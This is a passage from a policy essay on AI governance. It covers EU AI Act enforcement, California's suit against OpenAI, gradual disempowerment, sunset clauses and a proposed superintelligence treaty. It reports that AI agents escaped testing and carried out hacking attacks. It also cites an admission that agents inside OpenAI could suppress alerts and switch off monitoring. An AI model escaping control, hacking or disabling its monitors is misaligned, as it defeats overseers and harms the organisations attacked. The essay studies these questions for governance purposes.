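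Staff numbers would matter less if the law applied at the right stage of a system's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT project that mapped AI rules and found that they concentrate on the late stages, when a company is already selling or running the system. The July attack happened before those stages, during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Act does not apply to testing itself but does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

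On that reading of the AI Act, officials can act only after a company's safeguards have failed. Under Ball's scheme, an inspector could ask beforehand how strong the safeguards were, because the certificate would cover a firm's research practices as well as its products. The proposal is stronger than the AI Act on this point, though only for companies that chose to take part.

### How practices and rules changed

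OpenAI changed its practices well before governments asked it detailed questions. The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the attack. Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

| Days after the announcement | OpenAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Says it will slow work on Astra | |
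| 34 or 39 | | EU asks developers general questions about safety |
| 38 | Restarts a large training run | |
| 61 | Stops training its most capable models | |
| 72 | Resumes training | |
| 108 | | EU asks OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
| 118 | | California sues |

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a company can switch off its own computers immediately, while a government has to gather evidence first. But OpenAI had already stopped and restarted training twice by the time officials asked their questions in November. They did at least ask the right questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they asked about every case of a model escaping, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The scientific panel contributed questions, which suggests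 that the Office is learning what to investigate.

European lawmakers also amended the AI Act itself, postponing some rules of the kind that advocates of small steps usually praise. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit decisions and policing. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A law called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the duties themselves have not changed and that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

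Bias in hiring tools is a typical harm for an incremental institution to address, but rejected applicants in Europe must now wait sixteen more months for the high-risk duties meant to protect them. Lawmakers had no results to guide the delay because the duties had never applied. A delay can still be sensible if firms do not yet know how to comply. Nobody will be able to judge before 2028 whether the duties work.

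The same law shows how quickly lawmakers can act when a harm is visible and few people defend it. It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, from 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a separate law to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

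American states have been adding rules as well. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to strengthen safeguards and called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. An audit could supply the outside check that was missing when OpenAI decided to resume training, but the first is more than a year away.

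### Who has to obey

Voluntary limits had some effect in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development because its own Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards. It suggests that this could be the first such slowdown over cyber risks by a leading AI company. OpenAI gave up time that it could have used to compete.

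OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had already shown how easily a company can withdraw a limit it set for itself. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as the publication Transformer described in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so Anthropic dropped the promise for the case in which the public most needed it. OpenAI could weaken its framework in the same way. The revision it announced in August tightened its standards, but the company would also decide on any revision that loosened them. Pettit would count both sets of rules as limits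 that the powerful choose to respect.

Collective promises have the same weakness. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It commits the companies to strong internal controls, and the Associated Press report mentions an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that broke them would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord could still help if all the signatories kept it, because none would then fall behind the others by being careful. It is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to know whether it will help.

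Since 2 August, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November, the only steps it had publicly described were requests for information, some to leading developers and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen says that enforcement always starts with such requests and that formal investigations may follow. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would bar a leading American model from the European market, or whether courts would uphold its reading of the AI Act.

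California has taken the toughest action so far, using laws much older than modern AI. Attorney General Bonta's suit of 16 November invokes general rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general has gone further in one respect by asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models until a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry and that a coalition of 15 states led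 by Iowa has asked OpenAI for information.

These cases support Lindblom's view that agencies with different concerns can catch what others neglect. The agencies didn't need a new AI regulator, and no single official could stop them all. California sued even though the industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. But a lawsuit can take years, and this one came after an attack. Trump has also signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, so companies may yet escape some of the newer rules.

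A duty to publish is one of the lightest burdens a legislature can impose, but even that can be hard to enforce. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models.

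### Who can object

OpenAI will be able to contest every allegation before a judge. The company says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and no court has yet tested the state's claims. Developers can also challenge the Commission's view that the AI Act covers escaped models. These rights slow enforcement, but they keep officials from dominating the companies they regulate.

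Members of the public have fewer ways to object, though more than they had a year ago. Europeans can complain to the authorities or go to court over a system that makes fake nudes. Anyone can comment on the Commission's draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The White House accord gives citizens no comparable way to object. If a company broke its promise, anyone harmed as a result would have to rely on some other law.

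People also need to know what happened before they can object to it, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and cooperated with Bonta's office. A court can order a company to produce documents, so the lawsuit may show which account is more accurate.

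The lawsuit may also make other companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's admission, published in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A competitor that found the same problem and kept quiet would have given him less evidence. Aviation regulators have long addressed this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar policy for AI developers would probably lead to more reports, but if it covered serious negligence, it would also weaken the lawsuits that now put the most pressure on developers.

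## Can step-by-step governance itself let power concentrate?

Governments and courts could respond to the July attack because it had a date, a victim and a company to hold responsible. People could also lose power through changes that injure nobody in particular. A bank might let AI approve its loans and a ministry might let it draft regulations, and each decision would be sensible on its own. If officials judged each change separately, they could approve them all and end up with an economy and a government that people no longer direct.

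Lindblom's method can obscure a large change made in small steps, because officials compare each new policy with the present one and so their standard of comparison moves whenever they act. If a ministry hands a tenth of its remaining human decisions to AI every year, after 20 years people will make about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) of the decisions they used to make. But an official who compares each year with the one before will always see a fall of only a tenth.

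### Influence that nobody takes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary competition could permanently end human influence over society, even if no AI system seeks power and no person intends it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately by voting, shopping and going on strike. These systems also depend on human work, so they have had to keep people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

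People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns a wage herself. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Wages then shrink, and so does people's influence over what firms produce. Students also stop learning skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments while most economic activity served other purposes. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land and energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

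This could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those assistants distort their users' judgement but make them faster, work that reflects the distorted judgement will still win.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas that badly harmed their believers have tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume stories could keep such ideas in circulation without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. People spread those posts themselves, presumably for fun,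 which weakens the example.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who lives off taxes on wages has a reason to educate workers, and one whose soldiers can refuse orders has a reason not to fire on crowds. AI could supply the revenue, paperwork and policing instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the result to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing the use of AI and recommends passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. It overstates the comparison with oil states by wrongly saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that accountable institutions can survive such a change if people build them first.

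Incrementalists may find the argument about remedies the hardest to answer. If AI takes people's wages, a government might give them a basic income, much like the guaranteed minimum that Popper recommended. But people would then depend on the state when it no longer depended on their taxes. A reform can succeed in one area and still leave people weaker in another. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", since companies will have reasons to evade them and countries that adopt them may fall behind.

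### Would people let it happen?

In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear, but he argues that all income will then go to people who own capital unless AI systems own property. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Human owners would also remain the main customers for both goods and culture. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would gradually lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

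Davidson thinks a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI and an extreme concentration of power among people are each about ten times more likely than all of humanity losing control to aligned AI. This concedes a great deal to anyone worried about domination. He accepts that economic and political changes could concentrate power in a small elite even if none of its members tried to seize it. Someone who lives on an allowance that a few owners or officials could stop at will is dominated in Pettit's sense, however generous the allowance.

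Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone whose only possible income comes from shares has nothing to fall back on if she loses them. The economic part of Davidson's reply therefore depends on the state continuing to serve people's interests, which is one of the points in dispute.

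His best point is that a gradual danger gives people years to study it and respond, perhaps with help from better AI, whereas a sudden takeover may give them no time. This is reassuring only if the warning signs appear before people lose the means to act on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets software drive its buses depends on the software, but it can go back to human drivers as long as some people can still drive a bus and voters can order the change.

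Institutions would also have to pay attention to slow changes, which they often don't. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises use up the money and expertise needed for prevention. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the capacity to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. In 2026, the European Union behaved roughly as Sahoo would expect when it quickly banned AI-generated nudes and postponed its rules on hiring tools.

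In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. They describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, although new machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained for limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much.

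This makes it less likely that people everywhere will steadily lose power. But Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If AI removes that need, workers will have the most bargaining power early on, when they have the least evidence of harm.

### Eighteen months

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the first audits of AI developers in 2028, about 18 months later. AI may change a great deal in that time. Researchers measure progress partly by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months, growing about 23-fold. If models could handle one-hour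 tasks when the law was signed, their successors would handle tasks of nearly three working days before the first audit.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024.

| If task length doubles every | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
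| 89 days | 6.2 | about 71 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 6 times |

Nobody can be sure which row is right. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few suitable tasks of that length. The best models have already reached that range. Forecasters also disagree about where the trend leads. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system moved from mid-2030 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a stricter definition and reported a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century.

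The delay leaves 18 months without the audits, during which a company could build and use several generations of models. Being able to do tasks 23 times as long does not make a model 23 times as dangerous, and an auditor in 2028 can examine whatever models exist by then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to become much faster once AI can replace human researchers, perhaps compressing a century of technological change into a decade. At that rate, 18 months would bring as much change as 15 years do now, and learning by trial and error would be too slow. They imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, so that it lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been far riskier. Ordinary procedure can also delay urgent meetings. American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid-19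 vaccine almost a month after its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice.

Planners face the same problem. A worldwide treaty usually takes longer to agree on than a state law, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb. Scher and colleagues hope to save time by drafting their treaty now, so leaders can adopt it quickly once they are worried enough. This would help, but leaders would then grant drastic powers when people had the least time to debate them. Incremental governments can also prepare before a crisis by writing emergency procedures and training inspectors.

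### What the first institutions rule out

Early decisions about AI can also limit later ones, an effect that social scientists call *path dependence*. In Jedlička's example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Once people have built tracks, trains and stations to fit a gauge, they keep it even if another would have been better.

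Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, expected the same of AI institutions. New bodies are hard to change once they exist, and governments in a crisis tend to use existing bodies and laws because that is quicker. The first institutions will therefore "constrain" or "catalyse" whatever comes next. That is why European officials had to argue that the AI Act, written mainly for systems on the market, covered OpenAI's escaped agents.

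Path dependence can also give some people lasting power over others. Stix describes a body that only coordinates AI policy among its members. It promotes whatever those members already agree on, and the richest can dominate that agreement or take part in several such bodies at once. Countries outside may have to live with the results. A government could become dependent on a company in the same way. If it runs its benefits system on one developer's model, its staff, records and software fit that model more closely every year, so the developer can demand more before leaving becomes worthwhile for the government.

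A blueprint doesn't avoid this problem, and may make it worse by creating more institutions at once. Scher and colleagues' treaty would begin with two governments in charge, and every country joining later would enter a system those two had designed. Small steps can at least differ from one another. If several states try different kinds of audit, a poor design in one need not become the standard for all. States also need a realistic way to change course, such as contracts that let a government move its records to another supplier.

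### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers in their proposed treaty, but they think the present path is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, control of superintelligence would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", who might then rule permanently.

This claim assumes that a private company, possibly working with government agencies, builds a superintelligence under very little public oversight. It also assumes that the superintelligence follows its makers' wishes and gives its controllers power that nobody else can match. Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the number.

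The assumption about alignment is in tension with Scher and colleagues' view that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. If a superintelligence is misaligned, nobody controls it. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence and, if it is aligned, there is a 50 per cent chance that it leads to permanent rule by a few people. The overall risk of such rule is then 5 per cent if the chance of alignment is 10 per cent, and 40 per cent if the chance of alignment is 80 per cent. The argument about tyranny should therefore worry optimists about alignment most. People who share Scher and colleagues' pessimism already have a stronger reason to support the treaty, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone.

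Rivals could also prevent one company from dominating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. To rule the rest, one group would have to turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Scher and colleagues think this could happen if AI began to improve itself, since the feedback might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. That is possible, but the claim then depends on another uncertain forecast.

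Public oversight has grown since they wrote, through the European Commission's new powers and California's lawsuit. But neither determines who would give orders to a superintelligence, so the assumption of little oversight is still plausible, though weaker than it was.

The comparison is also uneven because Scher and colleagues judge the present path by its current safeguards, but defend the treaty with safeguards that governments could add, such as shared control, narrow powers and transparency. A fair comparison would consider possible improvements to both.

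Private power can grow without a superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the owners of AI could turn wealth into political influence, then use that influence to become even richer. This slower process does not depend on MIRI's assumptions about a single decisive machine, and ordinary laws might interrupt it.

### Steps that limit power

Incremental governance can address concentrated power as well as faulty products. Competition authorities can block a merger that would give one company control of something its rivals need, such as chips. Legislatures can make developers disclose their most capable internal systems and name the people who can change those systems' instructions. They can also limit the state's own use of AI, for instance by requiring a human officer to approve every arrest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across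 democratic countries, and keeping the best models available to many parties. Governments could begin all of this without agreeing on a long-term goal for AI.

Some of these remedies conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to remove people from decisions, and breaking up a dominant company increases competition. The company's chief executive would lose power, but each new firm would have a stronger reason to skip slow human checks. Wider access to powerful models would likewise reduce the power of a few companies, but more people could then make a catastrophic mistake. A rule that binds all competitors would remove part of the competitive pressure, because firms that keep people in charge would not be at a disadvantage to others under the same rule. Firms in other countries could still undercut them, so some limits will need international agreement, though governments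 can negotiate that for one practice at a time.

Drifting is dangerous, but a plan might not be safer. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The MIRI treaty would slow it by preventing more capable models, but people could keep using existing ones, and companies could keep replacing workers with them. The treaty's monitoring would also give officials new powers, which could concentrate authority among them.

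Defenders of small steps need to show that the steps together are enough to keep power from concentrating. They could measure human influence against a fixed starting point, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. They also need rules that take effect before the systems they govern are in use, and people outside the companies and ministries who can reverse a decision. If human influence kept falling for years despite every reform, incrementalists would have to accept by their own standards that the method had failed.

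Defenders of a comprehensive plan need to show that it would leave less unchecked power than the best available set of small steps, counting the power of inspectors and council members as well as company heads. Scher and colleagues compare their treaty only with a path that few incrementalists defend, in which companies face almost no oversight.

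## Can control be kept temporary and answerable?

Inspectors and council members are easier to trust with power if it ends on a known date and somebody else can overrule them in the meantime. Lawmakers can set an expiry date or specify a test that ends the restriction once it is met. They can also limit what officials may look at, phase in a measure, and divide power among bodies that check one another. Governments have tried all of these, with mixed results.

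### Powers with an expiry date

A sunset clause shifts the burden of winning a legislative majority from a law's opponents to its supporters. The law expires unless a majority votes to renew it, so opponents only have to block renewal instead of winning a majority for repeal.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with an expiry date for sixteen of the Act's surveillance powers. Two of those powers, along with a related one from 2004, repeatedly came up for renewal.

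| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Extended it twice by a few weeks, then made 14 of the 16 powers permanent |
| December 2009 | Extended the rest by two months, then by a year |
| February 2011 | Extended them by three months, then by four years |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day or so, then renewed them with tighter rules |
| December 2019 | Extended them by three months |
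| March 2020 | Failed to agree on terms, so they lapsed |

Two of the sixteen powers therefore lapsed after more than eighteen years, but investigators could keep using them in cases that had already begun.

For most of that time, the public could not judge whether the powers deserved renewal. Section 215, one of the two, let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a secret court repeatedly approved this after hearing only the government's side. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013. An independent oversight board later reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised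 the collection, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The approaching deadline gave reformers bargaining power only once they knew how the law was being used.

British experience is also mixed. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The act was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended within about two years, as planned. Voters felt the Covid restrictions every day and could follow the number of infections. Terrorism has no visible end, and a politician who votes against renewal risks blame for the next attack. Superintelligence is more like terrorism in this respect, though a few cases can't show how often such powers lapse.

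Time limits also depend on people who can enforce them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the dictators of the Roman Republic, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, reportedly won his war and resigned within sixteen days. Rost thinks the limit worked while a dictator was not much stronger than those around him and would face consequences for staying in office. Sulla later held the office with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar took it for life, each with an army that the Senate could not match.

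### Temporary institutions and Intelsat

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. He fears that governments could use advanced AI to enforce a commitment forever. He thinks temporary terms are especially suitable for questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to settle, such as the rights of AI systems or the governance of a project to build AGI.

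Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789, arguing that every law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He took the number from mortality tables, which indicated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead about 19 years later. Madison replied that a government that kept expiring would lose people's respect, and that the country might have no government if people failed to agree on the next one. A similar gap could arise if an AI control expired before people agreed on its replacement, which would worry anyone relying on that control to prevent extinction.

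MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in computation, so that a law would end once the world's computers had performed a certain number of operations. This would bring the review forward if progress sped up. Suppose the term equals 20 years of computing at today's rate, and the rate triples every year. After *T* years, computers will have done the equivalent of (3ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 3 years of computing at today's rate, which reaches 20 after about 2.9 years. But anyone who controls the amount of computing could also change when the term ends. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, so if its term were measured in computation, it could delay its own expiry by allowing fewer chips.

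MacAskill's main example of a temporary institution is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. He and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations for permanent terms began in 1969, the year the network reached every inhabited continent, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973.

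| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through an agreed procedure |

Even in the interim period, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5 per cent of the vote on top of the American share, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with the Americans, Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

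The Europeans accepted an American majority because the United States had promised to renegotiate, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink before the promised renegotiation. The United States wanted control early so that it could choose the kind of satellite. It chose a design that suited poorer countries, whose support it wanted in the Cold War. The network was already running by the time the United States lost its majority.

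Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes give up its majority on terms it agreed to in advance. It also shows that a temporary body can make lasting decisions. If an interim council allowed somebody to build a superintelligence, its successors might have nothing left to renegotiate, even if the council expired on schedule.

AI could also increase the leader's advantage, whereas the American lead in satellites shrank over time. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to trade future influence for control now. Still, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill favours a project with a monopoly on developing AGI. He wants it to avoid locking in major decisions and to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. When the project's first term ended, its weaker members could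 insist on changing the agreement only if the project still needed something from them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both would have bargaining power as long as the project had to buy from them.

### Who decides that the danger has passed?

Setting an end date for a restriction makes little sense if nobody knows how long the danger will last. An exit condition instead ends the restriction when a stated test is met. Scher and colleagues suggest several for their treaty, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, but they leave the details open.

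A record of success is hard to interpret. If a method works in *n* independent trials with no failures, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would use models within the treaty's limits, and a method that keeps a weaker model honest may not work on one capable enough to recognise a test. Nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, so someone has to judge how far the results apply to it.

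A consensus depends on who takes part in it. The treaty's officials would decide which research to allow, and people who thought the danger was exaggerated might leave the field. Companies that wanted the halt to end could push the consensus the other way by funding optimists. Agreement would be more convincing if it included people who stood to lose from it.

Governments could make the test more specific before imposing the halt. For instance, one team could secretly train a harmful goal into a model, and another would have to find and remove it. They would repeat this with larger models, and the treaty would state in advance how often the second team had to succeed. Everyone could then see whether the researchers had passed, although passing would not prove that superintelligence was safe.

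The voting rule may matter more than the test. Under the draft, the halt continues until every member of the Executive Council agrees to end it. Suppose that at some review each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to end the halt.

| Rule at the review | Chance that the halt ends with two members | With five members |
|---|---|---|
| It ends only if all agree to end it | 9% | 0.2% |
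| It ends unless all agree to renew it | 51% | 83% |
| It ends unless a majority renews it | 51% | 16% |

The members' opinions are the same in every row. Scher and colleagues chose the first rule so that the treaty would withstand short-term pressure to relax it. But adding countries to the council, which would make it more representative, would also make the halt almost impossible to end. Real governments influence one another, so the actual chances would be less extreme.

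Reversing the rule creates the danger Madison saw, because an unrelated dispute could end the halt while AI was still dangerous. Governments could reduce this risk by letting the treaty expire in stages. If members failed to renew it, the ban on research might lapse while large data centres still had to report what they were doing. Officials would have a reason to justify the strictest measures, but a missed vote would not end all controls.

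Council members could also gain by refusing to lift the halt. An official who lifted it too soon could cause a catastrophe, while nobody could identify the patients who would have lived if AI had advanced. Inspectors would keep their jobs, and the United States and China would keep their authority over everyone else's chips. But both governments would also want the economic and military benefits of better AI. The one that expected to win a new race would have reason to declare alignment solved, and its rival would have reason to deny it, so their decision might reflect the balance of power more than safety.

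A separate panel, with fixed terms and no role in running the halt, could decide whether researchers had passed the test. The council could overrule the panel but would have to publish its reasons. The draft already provides for a conference of all members every three years, but only to assess how the treaty is working. The conference could also hear from the panel and vote on renewal, though any amendment would still need the council's consensus.

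### When officials know more than their critics

Rost proposes six tests for an authority that is more capable than the people it governs. He designed them for an AI system with political power, but he first tries them on human institutions such as central banks. The last column applies them to Scher and colleagues' draft.

| Test | What it asks | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the authority have a right to decide? | Two governments decide for every member |
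| Accountability | Must officials explain themselves and face penalties? | The council can dismiss the head of the technical body, but members cannot dismiss the council |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Only the council can end it, though a country can leave |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions? | Countries can complain to the council, and researchers can ask the technical body to redraw the boundary of restricted work |
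| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | Small training runs need no permission |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive if it fails? | American and Chinese intelligence services check compliance separately |

Rost considers failing any one of six tests enough to reject a proposal for AI rule, but admits that existing institutions do not perfectly satisfy all six. Someone could accept the treaty despite a weak result in one row, but should expect accountability and correction to need the most repair.

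His most useful point is that checks on an authority can fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but its governor still has to testify to legislators, who can eventually replace her. These checks work separately because legislators can see inflation for themselves and hire their own economists. If overseers can't judge an authority's work, they learn little from its documents or testimony and won't know when to punish it.

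Rost is writing about superhuman AI, but a research ban could produce a milder version of the same problem among humans. Nobody could teach or publish the banned methods, so after twenty years few outsiders would know enough to say that one was harmless. The head of the technical body would also decide whether the public learned the details of its tests on new models. National legislatures could appoint their own scientists, who would have access to the restricted work and report to the legislatures instead of the council. The secret court in the phone-records case shows why these scientists would also need to hear from critics.

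Rost's account helps explain how narrow powers tend to grow. A legislature may give a successful body more to do, a crisis may push it past its mandate, or the mandate may be unclear. The wording of Section 215 was unclear enough that officials read "relevant" to cover the phone records of people with no link to terrorism. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body would have a thirty-day emergency power covering the training and chip limits as well as research. A stricter version would forbid a second emergency order on the same subject.

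A right to object is worth little if officials can ignore the objection. Rost describes a European Union rule that makes the Commission reconsider a proposed law if national parliaments holding a third of the votes object. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it. The rule would have allowed the Commission to go ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

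The treaty's disputes procedure is faster but no more independent. A country accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can ask the council to judge. A scientist who wanted her topic removed from the list would apply to the division that drew it up. For an independent review, she would need a court outside the treaty's technical body, with access to the secret evidence and the power to order a change.

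### Preparing to slow down

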